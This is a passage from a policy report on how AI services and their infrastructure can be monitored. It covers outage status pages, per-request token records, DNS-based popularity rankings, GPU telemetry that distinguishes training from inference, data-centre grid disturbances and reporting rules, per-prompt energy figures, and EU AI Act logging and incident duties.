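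Status pages are less useful for judging how badly a particular customer is affected. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) notes that availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types. If a model with 2 per cent of the traffic fails completely for an hour, a business that depends on it has no service from it for that hour, but the monthly figure for all requests falls by less than 0.003 percentage points.

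The wording can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's title suggests worse answers, but eight minutes after the first post the page still referred only to "a potential issue". Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) has a similar title, but its updates describe failed requests. Customers can't tell from such titles whether to resend a request or distrust the answers they already have.

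Providers often explain the cause of an outage only later, if at all. During an outage in July 2026, OpenAI said it was working with an outside infrastructure company. Almost two hours after opening the incident, it had not named the company or given the cause, the region, the failure rate or the number of customers affected, according to btw.media. OpenAI did publicly attribute another 2026 outage to a configuration change that was incompatible with one of its internal services.

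Some outside monitors relay the provider's reports rather than making their own measurements. Pingoru (2026) checks OpenAI's status page every five minutes, so it cannot detect a problem before OpenAI reports one. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded an incident of 4 hours and 24 minutes. IsAIDownNow opened the record in the same minute as OpenAI's first notice. Its rules allow an official notice to trigger a record, so the matching times only weakly confirm when the incident started.

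Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, is more independent but less precise. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and Downdetector users also reported problems with Gemini. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) notes that the three companies gave no clear cause. It suggests that the cause may have been shared cloud or network equipment, or users overloading one service after leaving another. Complaints alone can't show which explanation is right, but a monitor that sends its own requests to each service can at least establish which ones failed and in what order.

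### What customers need to be told

When requests fail, customers need to know within minutes which models, products and regions are affected, so they can decide whether to wait or switch to another service. Providers already come close to telling them this, but in less detail.

A suspected drop in quality is harder to report because an early notice may turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI's Codex investigation shows how long it can take to find out. But within a day of opening an investigation, a provider could tell business customers which model it is examining and what symptoms users have described, and mark the notice as unconfirmed. In August 2025, such a notice might have reached customers before the worst hour of the routing fault. A hospital could then have added human checks, while someone using Claude for recipes could have ignored the notice.

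Once the provider has confirmed a fault, customers need to know which of their requests it affected, not just the overall percentage. Suppose an airline's chatbot answered 1,000 questions about refunds while 0.8 per cent of requests were going to the wrong servers. If the airline knew only the percentage, it would have to recheck all 1,000 answers, but a list of the affected requests would reduce that to about eight. Anthropic worked out how many Claude Code users had received a misrouted message, so it could apparently link that fault to individual accounts. Giving each customer a list of its own affected requests would pose little risk to privacy, though it would reveal something about how the provider runs its machines.

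Users need advance notice of planned changes to default settings and a way to keep the old setting. When Anthropic changed a default in March 2026, it explained the change inside Claude Code and let users choose more reasoning, but most kept the new default.

Legal duties to report serious incidents are unlikely to produce much of this, because they concern much graver harm than a few weeks of poorer answers. Business customers can instead ask for it in their contracts. When Anthropic published its April 2026 account, it reset the usage limits of all subscribers. The reset gave them more use of Claude but did not help them identify which of their earlier work to check.

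## What cloud hosts, networks and chips can record

A provider needs the time, account and server of each request, but not the conversation, to tell an airline which of its chatbot's requests went to a faulty server. Networks and chips also produce measurements that contain no text. Hosts and infrastructure operators already collect much of this data for billing and maintenance, and it is less sensitive than conversations, so it should be easier to share with outsiders. It shows much less than conversations do about what people use AI for.

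### The record of each request

Each answer comes with a usage record that gives the customer the request's counts of input, output and reasoning tokens. Anthropic's record also has two counts for caching, according to Ansari. A chatbot usually sends the same long instructions with every question, so the host can store its work on them and reuse it. One count covers newly stored input, and the other covers reused input.

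The table shows what the record might look like for one question to the airline's chatbot. The numbers are invented.

| Count | Tokens | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Input reused from the cache | 5,500 | The airline sends long standing instructions |
| New input | 60 | The question was short |
| Reasoning | 900 | The model did a lot of work before it replied |
| Answer | 150 | The traveller received about a paragraph |

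Reasoning makes up 86 per cent of the text the model generated here, so estimating the host's workload from the visible answers would give a figure far too low.

Averages of these token counts can quickly reveal some changes in a service. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026, reasoning tokens per request should have fallen the same day. But the counts don't show whether an answer was right or what the question was about. An answer with a stray Thai word uses about as many tokens as a good one, and a question about a refund can use as many as a question about an illness.

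Hosts handle location differently. Anthropic's customers can restrict processing to the United States or allow it anywhere. OpenAI's standard platform has no regional monitoring, though some customers can fix the region for new projects. All four companies that Ansari studied link each request to an account, but this falls short of the identity checks that banks carry out. In the airline's case, the account belongs to the airline, so the host may know nothing about the traveller.

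### What domain look-ups can show

Network companies can observe AI services from outside. When someone opens ChatGPT's website, their device first requests the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, runs a public resolver, 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare groups the web addresses that belong to each AI service and ranks the services by the look-ups the resolver receives, partly with machine learning. It used to publish this ranking once a year but began updating it daily in February 2025.

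The ranking needs no cooperation from AI companies, and it is much faster than their own usage statistics. Belson's *No hallucinations here* reports that the Chinese service DeepSeek first appeared in ninth place on 26 January 2025 and was third by 29 January. Cloudflare's *ChatGPT's rivals, Kwai's quiet rise* (2025), a review of the whole year, reports that DeepSeek climbed from outside the top 20 to third between 28 January and 3 February. The exact days are uncertain, but in both accounts DeepSeek reached third place within about a week.

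ChatGPT reached 33rd place among all internet services on 25 November 2025, but nobody can work out its traffic or number of users from its rank. Cloudflare warns that a service can drop in the ranking without losing traffic, because others may have grown faster. This also makes weekly patterns harder to interpret. ChatGPT and Claude rank higher on weekdays, while Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek rank higher at weekends. ChatGPT and Claude are probably used more at work, but Claude could lose a place on a Saturday simply because people use other services more.

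The number of look-ups can also differ from the number of conversations. Devices remember an address for a while, so one look-up may cover a long exchange, and an app running in the background may cause look-ups when nobody is asking anything. Look-up records also don't show most use of AI through other companies' products. When a traveller uses an AI service on an airline's website, for example, the traveller's phone looks up only the airline's address. The airline's computers then contact the model's host, perhaps sending thousands of requests after a single look-up.

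Services that share web addresses cause further errors. The Chinese chatbot Doubao ranks seventh among AI services in Australia and second in Angola. Cloudflare says this may be because the international version, which has a different name, uses some of Doubao's addresses. Meta AI stayed outside the top ten in 2025, but many people use it inside WhatsApp and Instagram, so their look-ups probably count towards those apps.

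The ranking also covers only people whose devices use Cloudflare's resolver. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that the company answers about 67 million look-ups a second, although this includes a second service that answers queries about its customers' own sites. A sample of that size makes random error negligible, but it can still over-represent some countries and kinds of user. The ranking is best for noticing changes, such as the sudden arrival of a new service. A regulator would still have to ask the provider how many people were using it.

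Cloudflare also hosts open-weight models and publishes figures on their popularity. These are useful because little is known about how such models are used. However, they measure each model's share of customer accounts, so a customer with ten million requests may count no more than one with ten.

### What chips can measure

Token counts and look-ups come from the use of finished models. They cannot show whether a data centre is also training a new model, which involves adjusting its parameters using examples. Rules for advanced AI often apply to training above a certain size, so regulators may need to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests.

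Inference and training put different demands on a chip. For inference, the chip makes a forward pass through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass to work out how to correct the parameters, then updates them. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. These steps leave a pattern in the chip's power and memory use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise that pattern from nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, the amount of memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, and the data moving in and out. The software took each reading once per second, did not measurably slow the chips, and had no access to the code, the model or the training data. A more detailed profiling tool that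 other researchers have used adds at least 1,200 per cent to a job's running time.

When the operator was honest, the software was 98.2 per cent accurate at identifying whether a chip was training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Accuracy dropped noticeably but stayed above 90 per cent when Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another.

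Even with 98.2 per cent accuracy, the software can produce many false alarms. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training jobs but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Suppose a host runs 1,000 jobs and ten of them are training. The software would probably find all ten but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A host could avoid most of these errors by checking only jobs that occupied thousands of chips for weeks, which are the ones regulators care about most.

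Operators can falsify counters they control, so the readings alone are weak evidence when an operator has something to hide. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured a chip's power supply with a type of probe an auditor could own. They distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, but an auditor would need physical access to the machines.

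### Cloud companies as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud companies much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and help to stop illegal payments. Cloud companies could play a similar role for customers who use enough computing power to build or run the most advanced AI. A few cloud companies serve many AI developers, and they already keep much of the data they would need for billing and managing their machines.

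Governments could use aggregate data from these records to track how computing power is distributed across the economy. They could also find out who is behind a very large project, or trace how a system was developed after it caused harm. Heim and colleagues propose that regulators get high-level figures on request, while the host keeps the detailed records unless an investigation or court case requires them.

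Cloud hosts can already use billing records to estimate how much computation a customer has used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that. The total is 10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The host doesn't need to know the average precisely here, since the total would exceed 10^25 even at 20 per cent.

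But the bill would be the same if the customer had trained thirty small models or had only answered users' questions. Heim and colleagues thought hosts could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference with data they already had, and Rahman and Tajdari's result supports this. A host would currently have to look at the customer's code and data to find out what the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

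In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

AI developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality. A jump in a company's computing use could reveal that it had started training a new model months before it announced one. Several cloud companies also build their own models, so they would be keeping detailed records on competitors. Heim and colleagues reply that the rules would cover only a few very large customers, and that privacy laws such as the GDPR protect individuals much more than companies. They would apply the same rules to a cloud company's own AI projects, although the company would be keeping records on itself.

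Their reply works better for training than for AI services. A company that trains a large model typically signs up for a long, expensive job that the host can easily identify. A service receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how to keep records in practice at that level, and that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their proposal. A regulator could avoid most of the privacy problem by asking for monthly totals for each large business customer instead of records of single requests.

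Companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware have no host to keep records on them. If they rent hardware instead, the host can see how many chips they use and for how long, but not necessarily which model they run. Ansari concludes that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave this kind of use ungoverned. Strict rules could encourage it, or drive customers to cloud companies in other countries. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on wide international adoption.

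### An open archive of chip readings

To recognise training, software needs labelled examples: readings from chips whose work is known. Commercial AI laboratories run the largest jobs but would probably not publish labelled readings from them. Independent researchers could publish theirs, but their jobs are small. A 2026 proposal would therefore create an open observatory on publicly funded computing clusters.

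The observatory would start by publishing the chips' readings, with each job labeled as training, inference or other computing. Researchers anywhere could then develop classifiers, try to defeat them and compare different kinds of hardware. More clusters could join, and the observatory could later add measurements that do not depend on the chips' own counters. The long-term aim is an international body that sets common standards for measuring AI computing, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures does for physical units.

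The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips. Swiss researchers use it to develop Apertus, an open model whose parameters and training data are public, so they would have fewer secrets to protect than a company would. Switzerland's neutrality might also make the project more acceptable to the United States and China.

The readings would take up little storage. If Alps recorded nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips, it would collect about 7.8 billion numbers a day, or 31 gigabytes at four bytes each. Several research clusters already collect similar data. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used second-by-second readings from a university cluster, which came to 162 gigabytes over 31 days. The US supercomputer Polaris records how busy its chips are every five seconds, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable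 Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025).

Publicly funded supercomputers do not always make their data public, however. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses telemetry from Perlmutter, another US supercomputer. Only Perlmutter's staff can collect the data, and access is limited to authorised users.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has been more open. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) describes telemetry and job records that MIT released from a research cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) added labelled jobs from ten neural networks, much as the observatory would. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (November 2026) still used the 2021 readings to study how the electricity demand of AI data centres varies, which suggests that newer public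 data are scarce.

The later study also shows why careful documentation matters. The MIT readings leave out chips that had no job, so the researchers had to assume that each idle chip drew 40 watts. They also compared the readings with the start and end times of jobs and found that the timestamps were five hours off until 14 March 2021. Outsiders without the job records might have missed this error.

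### Galmon and the limits of the comparison

The model for the observatory is Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors navigation satellites. Galmon grew out of a failure of Galileo, the EU's counterpart to GPS, which stopped providing navigation and timing on 12 July 2019 and took about a week to recover. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Initial Service recovery actions underway* attributed the interruption to ground equipment.

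In *The State of Galileo as seen by an outsider*, Hubert recalls finding no information about what was happening. Hubert and other volunteers then built their own monitoring system, Galmon, with inexpensive receivers. By about January 2020, it had more than 50 receivers run by over 30 people. It published its raw data and sent automatic alerts when a satellite failed or its clock or reported orbit suddenly jumped.

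The EU had set up a centre to check Galileo's performance independently, but the centre's reports were not public. When Hubert wrote, the EU had also classified the findings of an inquiry into the outage. The official standard then required accurate positioning only 77 per cent of the time, so Galileo could fail for 6.9 days in a month and still meet it. Some of Galileo's suppliers and partners had started running Galmon's software.

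Galmon shows how quickly outsiders can build a monitoring system once they can get the data. But satellites have to broadcast their signals to be useful, and the EU publishes the format, so anyone can receive and interpret the signals without permission. In GPS World's *Why Galileo experienced a week long service outage*, a research group reports that it tried a commercial receiver and three smartphones during the outage, and none could get a position from Galileo.

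Chip readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator saves and publishes them. The operator can stop publishing at any time, whereas Galileo's operators cannot withhold its signal without shutting down the service.

The volunteers can also check what a satellite transmits, because Galmon compares the satellite's reported orbit with independent orbit data and with the frequency shift that its receivers measure. Someone who downloads a cluster's readings has little to compare them with, except perhaps the site's electricity demand. A company secretly breaking an agreement on training would also have a strong motive to mislead an observatory, whereas Galileo's operators had no reason to deceive the volunteers.

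Voluntary publication would mostly cover operators that nobody is worried about. A company might publish readings from one harmless cluster and use them to argue against stricter checks. For these reasons, the observatory could not verify an international agreement. It would also reveal almost nothing about how people use commercial AI services. It is still worth building as a research archive, especially since it would cost little.

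Operators can also be open by explaining faults publicly, as well as by broadcasting a signal. When a GPS fault sent out incorrect data in January 2016, the US Air Force published a full explanation the next day, according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*. Users of the military system learned the cause much sooner than users of Europe's civilian one because the Air Force chose to tell them.

The answer a user receives from an AI service is the closest thing to a satellite's signal. Customers can already test these answers on their own, but an equivalent of Galmon would be a shared network of testers in many countries who send the same questions at regular intervals and publish the raw results. The network could detect a fault that affected only one region or product, which a single tester might miss.

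Galmon's founders admit that in their hurry they overlooked data that academic networks were already sharing. An AI observatory could avoid that mistake by starting with the MIT collection.

### What happened when researchers tried to measure the internet

Internet researchers have spent decades trying to get data from private companies. *Challenges in measuring the Internet for the public Interest* (Clark and claffy, 2021) describes how access became harder. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the US National Science Foundation funded the first general-purpose internet backbone and required the collection and public release of data on its traffic and performance. When private companies took over in the mid-1990s, no government body took on the task of measuring the network as a whole.

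Private operators still measure their own networks, but they have little reason to share the results, which might reveal business secrets or make them look bad. Researchers sometimes negotiate a one-off agreement with a company. Often an employee of the company is a co-author, and other researchers cannot get the data to repeat the study. Anthropic's 2026 pilot avoided part of this problem by publishing the aggregate data.

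Researchers can also test a network from outside, but this has become less informative as more traffic has moved onto the private networks of cloud companies. AI services are an extreme case because a tester can measure the inputs and outputs, but nearly everything in between happens inside the host's data centres.

Clark and claffy write that compulsory reporting is expensive for everyone involved, and that the law often limits the data to the purposes named in the regulation, so scientists cannot use it. The same limit could apply to the records that Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep. A law requiring these records would need to name research as a permitted use from the start, or independent researchers might be unable to check the data that regulators receive.

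Privacy rules can also restrict research even after a company agrees to share data. Ethics boards and the GDPR require researchers to state their purpose before they collect personal data, which protects people but makes it hard to explore data for unexpected problems. Clark and claffy recommend studying what a company would risk by sharing each kind of data. For an AI host, hourly token counts for each customer would reveal far more about its business than a monthly total for the whole country.

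Long-term monitoring is also hard to fund. Research funders usually pay for projects of about three years, and a dataset may end when the doctoral student who maintained it graduates. Journals and conferences prefer new findings to repeated measurements, even though monitoring depends on repetition. An AI observatory would need permanent funding to keep collecting data.

A regulator can measure a service without obtaining companies' internal records. Since 2011, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission has measured the speed and delay of a sample of home broadband connections, and researchers have used the results. A regulator could similarly pay for a fixed set of test requests to the main AI services every hour. This would produce an independent record of failures, response times and large drops in quality without using any private conversations.

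## Electricity demand and the energy used per prompt

An electricity company can measure a data centre's power use without help from the AI services inside it, but the meter does not show how the site will react when something goes wrong on the grid. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and grid operators had not expected it.

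The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed at about 7 p.m. Automatic switches then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, as designed, because many faults clear on their own. This fault persisted, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds, with voltage falling to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

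Data centres protect their computers from such voltage dips with batteries or flywheels that take over at once. Most battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some of these sites also had a control that typically moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone switches it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

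### What the operators could not see

Grid operators could see demand fall but could not see the settings that caused it. NERC learned about the dip counters afterwards by talking to the data centres' owners. The owners had little reason to raise the matter, since their backup systems had worked. POWER Magazine points out that the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

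Ordinary control-room readings are also too slow to explain such an event. They typically refresh every few seconds, so a 42-millisecond dip can begin and end between two readings. To work out which site reacted to which dip, investigators need recorders that take many readings within each cycle of the current.

Changes in demand matter within seconds because supply and demand on a grid must always match. When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce too much and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous but warned that the risk would grow with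 the number of data centres.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A line failure at 7:56 a.m. led data centres to drop 2,970 MW, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published in PJM Inside Lines by the regional grid operator, PJM. The voltage then rose so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, which was almost 4 per cent of its load and slightly less than the two drops combined. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 minutes the standard allows.

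PJM reported in August that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. In November, when PJM was asking for new rules, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) called the sudden transfers serious threats. Both descriptions are defensible, since the operators coped but the losses had grown two and a half times in two years.

Faster readings alone would not have prevented either event. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that such drops happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Operators need to know beforehand how each site will behave, and need sites to stay connected through short disturbances (ride-through).

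### What grid authorities ask for

In 2025 NERC surveyed grid companies about large loads and found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. It followed up on 4 May 2026 with an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, that sets out seven actions. Under the alert, grid companies should ask each data centre for its highest and lowest expected demand, the fastest rate at which that demand can change, its backup-power settings and the share of electricity that goes to computers rather than cooling.

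They should also ask what the site is used for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. Planners need to know this because thousands of chips in a training job often work and pause together, which makes demand swing. The answer would also be useful to an AI regulator, who could check it against the chips' own power readings.

The alert also asks grid companies to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. The sampling rate is to be set site by site. The companies had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

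On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave NERC until 31 December to file binding standards for what both bodies call computational loads. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that the commission wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. The first three rows of the table come from the August drafts, which Meier (2026) summarises in *NERC Computational Load Update*. The last row comes from a Texas rule already in force.

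| Information | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for disconnection and recovery, amount of computing equipment, its expected use | At least every 13 months, and after major changes | Grid planners |
| Data for real-time monitoring | As the grid operator specifies | Grid operators |
| Recordings of circuit breakers, faults and longer disturbances | On request | Grid authorities |
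| Why a site failed to ride through a disturbance | Within 90 days of a request | The Texas grid operator |

The drafts therefore set no common interval for live data. One grid operator could require a reading every two seconds while its neighbour requires one every minute. This is reasonable for running two different grids, but it would make their records hard to compare.

The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC chose 50 MW because that threshold would cover 86 per cent of the data-centre load it expects in the United States by the end of 2027, compared with 80 per cent at 75 MW, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026). NERC expects that load to total about 79,500 MW. It had proposed a 20 MW threshold in April. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026)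 reports that the version that went to the final ballot in October kept the 50 MW threshold. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), and Brinckman expected a decision in early 2027.

These first standards will help NERC explain the next large loss, but they will not require data centres to stay connected. NERC plans to address staying connected during disturbances, known as ride-through, in 2027. It is also preparing a proposal that would make sites report unexpected disconnections and investigate their causes.

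Texas already has a ride-through rule. It took effect on 1 August 2026, according to the *PUCT Report* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The report estimates that ERCOT will spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on staff for the rule. According to Utility Dive, a site that fails to ride through a disturbance must explain why within 90 days of ERCOT's request and has another 90 days to draw up a corrective plan. In comments on the draft, ERCOT (2026) said it could also request recordings from the local utility or a power plant at the same site, so it would not have to rely on the data centre's account.

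Some older sites are exempt, although ERCOT may sometimes ask them to cut their demand (ERCOT, 2026). E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that large power users also dispute ERCOT's authority over retail customers. PJM's November 2026 proposal is stricter with existing sites and would require all those of 50 MW or more to comply within a year.

None of these authorities asks for prompts or answers.

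### Google's figure for one prompt

A site's meter can't show how much electricity one prompt uses, because only the provider knows how many prompts its machines handled. Google published the most detailed measurement by a large provider in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half.

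The researchers divided the energy used by each model behind the app by the number of prompts it handled, rather than metering each prompt. They then ranked the models by this average and took the figure for the model that handled the median prompt. The result is therefore one model's average, and it doesn't show how energy use differs between that model's short and long prompts.

The paper's main contribution is its breakdown, which shows how much the answer depends on what one counts.

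| Equipment | Energy (watt-hours) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory in the host computers | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines kept ready for sudden demand or failures | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and losses in power supply | 0.02 | 0.24 |

A company that counted only the active AI chips could report 0.14 watt-hours for the same prompt. Google also gives an estimate of 0.10 watt-hours under a narrower method that it considers common elsewhere. This estimate is lower than the 0.14 in Google's breakdown, so the two methods must differ in more than the equipment they leave out.

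Cooling and power losses add only 9 per cent to the energy used per prompt because Google's data centres are efficient. At a site where they added 50 per cent, the same prompt would take 0.33 watt-hours. Even Google's full count leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's device.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what the figure included. Nobody can tell from the two figures which service is more efficient. Google's figure is for May 2025 and is probably out of date, since Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the previous twelve months. The providers had not begun regular reporting by May 2026, when Ansari reviewed their documentation.

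### Why a median says little about total demand

At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt, a billion prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, an average of 10 MW. The data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid in 2024 had been drawing 150 times as much. A figure for typical text prompts can therefore explain little of the demand on a grid. The comparison doesn't show that Google's figure is wrong, because those sites did many other kinds of computing.

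When the study came out, Casey Crownhart noted in *MIT Technology Review* that Google had not disclosed how many prompts Gemini receives, and nobody can calculate the total electricity used without that number. Even the number of prompts would not be enough, because a median does not reflect the size of the largest values. If 99 people each send a prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours and one person gives an agent a long task that uses 100 watt-hours, the median is still 0.24, but the mean is about 1.24 and the agent task accounts for 81 per cent of the electricity.

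Long agent tasks are no longer rare. Simon P. Couch, a software developer, estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that a day of heavy work with Claude Code used as much energy as about 4,400 typical queries, or roughly one run of a dishwasher. This is one person's estimate, based on token counts and assumed energy per token, so it could be wrong by a large factor. Even if it were ten times too high, a figure for the median chat prompt would be almost no help in estimating that user's energy use.

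Total electricity use can rise even as the energy used per prompt falls. Google's environmental report for 2024 shows that its data centres used 27 per cent more electricity than the year before. More use, larger models and new products can outweigh gains in efficiency, and the public can only tell whether they have by looking at totals.

### The EU's yearly reports

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report such totals for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a hundredth of the threshold in NERC's draft standards. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators first had to report by September 2024, and now report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year.

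Each report gives the site's total electricity use, the share used by its computing equipment, its water use, its renewable energy and the waste heat it passes on to others. It also gives the capacity of the servers and the amount of data stored and transmitted. The European Commission uses these numbers to calculate several ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours, including 100 for computing equipment, has a ratio of 1.2.

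The ratio measures cooling and power losses well but does not measure waste inside the computers. An idle server counts as computing equipment, so a site full of idle machines can still score close to 1. This omission matters because, in Google's breakdown, idle machines used about as much energy as cooling and power losses.

The public sees only totals and averages for countries and for the EU as a whole. The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites unless the law protects it as a business secret. But the Commission's detailed rules of 2024 require the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. A town that wants to know how much water and power a local data centre uses may have to rely on what the operator chooses to publish.

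The reports also do not separate AI from other computing. Researchers can use them to track the growth of data centres in a country, but can't work out how much of that growth AI services caused or compare providers.

### Fast data for operators, yearly data for the public

Grid operators and the public could use data from the same electricity meter on very different schedules. An operator needs a site's demand within seconds, along with its backup settings, and can keep both confidential. The public needs figures that every company calculates in the same way, and a delay of several months does little harm.

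Publishing a data centre's annual electricity use is easier than companies sometimes suggest, because a yearly total reveals much less than live data. Live data could expose a new training run or help an attacker choose when to disrupt a grid. A site that draws 60 MW on average uses about 526 gigawatt-hours a year, whether it trained one model in March or answered questions all year. Confidentiality is therefore a strong reason to restrict live data but a weak reason to withhold the annual total, except perhaps at a site with a single customer.

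AI providers could publish the mean energy per request and the yearly number of requests, separately for text, images and agent tasks. The energy figures should include idle machines and cooling. Multiplying each mean by its number of requests and adding the results would give a yearly total that an auditor could check against the electricity meters, after allowing for training and other computing. A median can't be checked this way because multiplying it by the number of requests doesn't generally give the total energy used.

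## Logs and incident reports required by law

Data centres in the EU have to report their electricity use every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act will instead require companies to keep their own records of how their riskier AI systems run, and they will usually report to a regulator only after serious harm. California and New York also rely on incident reports, but from a much smaller group of companies.

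### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest logging and monitoring rules apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, education or policing. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act places duties on the provider (here, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

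**Logging (Article 12).** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people spot dangerous situations and follow how the system performs. The Act lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Makers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have much more freedom to decide what to record.

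Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as a data protection law, sets a different period.

**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its use and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission was originally supposed to set a mandatory common template for monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can therefore tailor their monitoring plans to their products, but regulators will find it harder to compare the results.

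**Serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must report an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. They are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the time limits:

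- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people in several EU countries

The reporting period begins when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a fault can go unnoticed for months without anyone missing a deadline.

A malfunction has to be reported only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The Commission's draft guidance lists wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Even if these rules had covered Claude in 2025, Anthropic would have had to report the weeks of poorer answers that summer only if they had led to such a harm.

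### Which duties apply today

The Omnibus postponed some of these duties but not others. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Duty | Start date | In effect now? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Answer the AI Office's requests for information about general-purpose models, or risk a fine | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
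| Monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | Formally |
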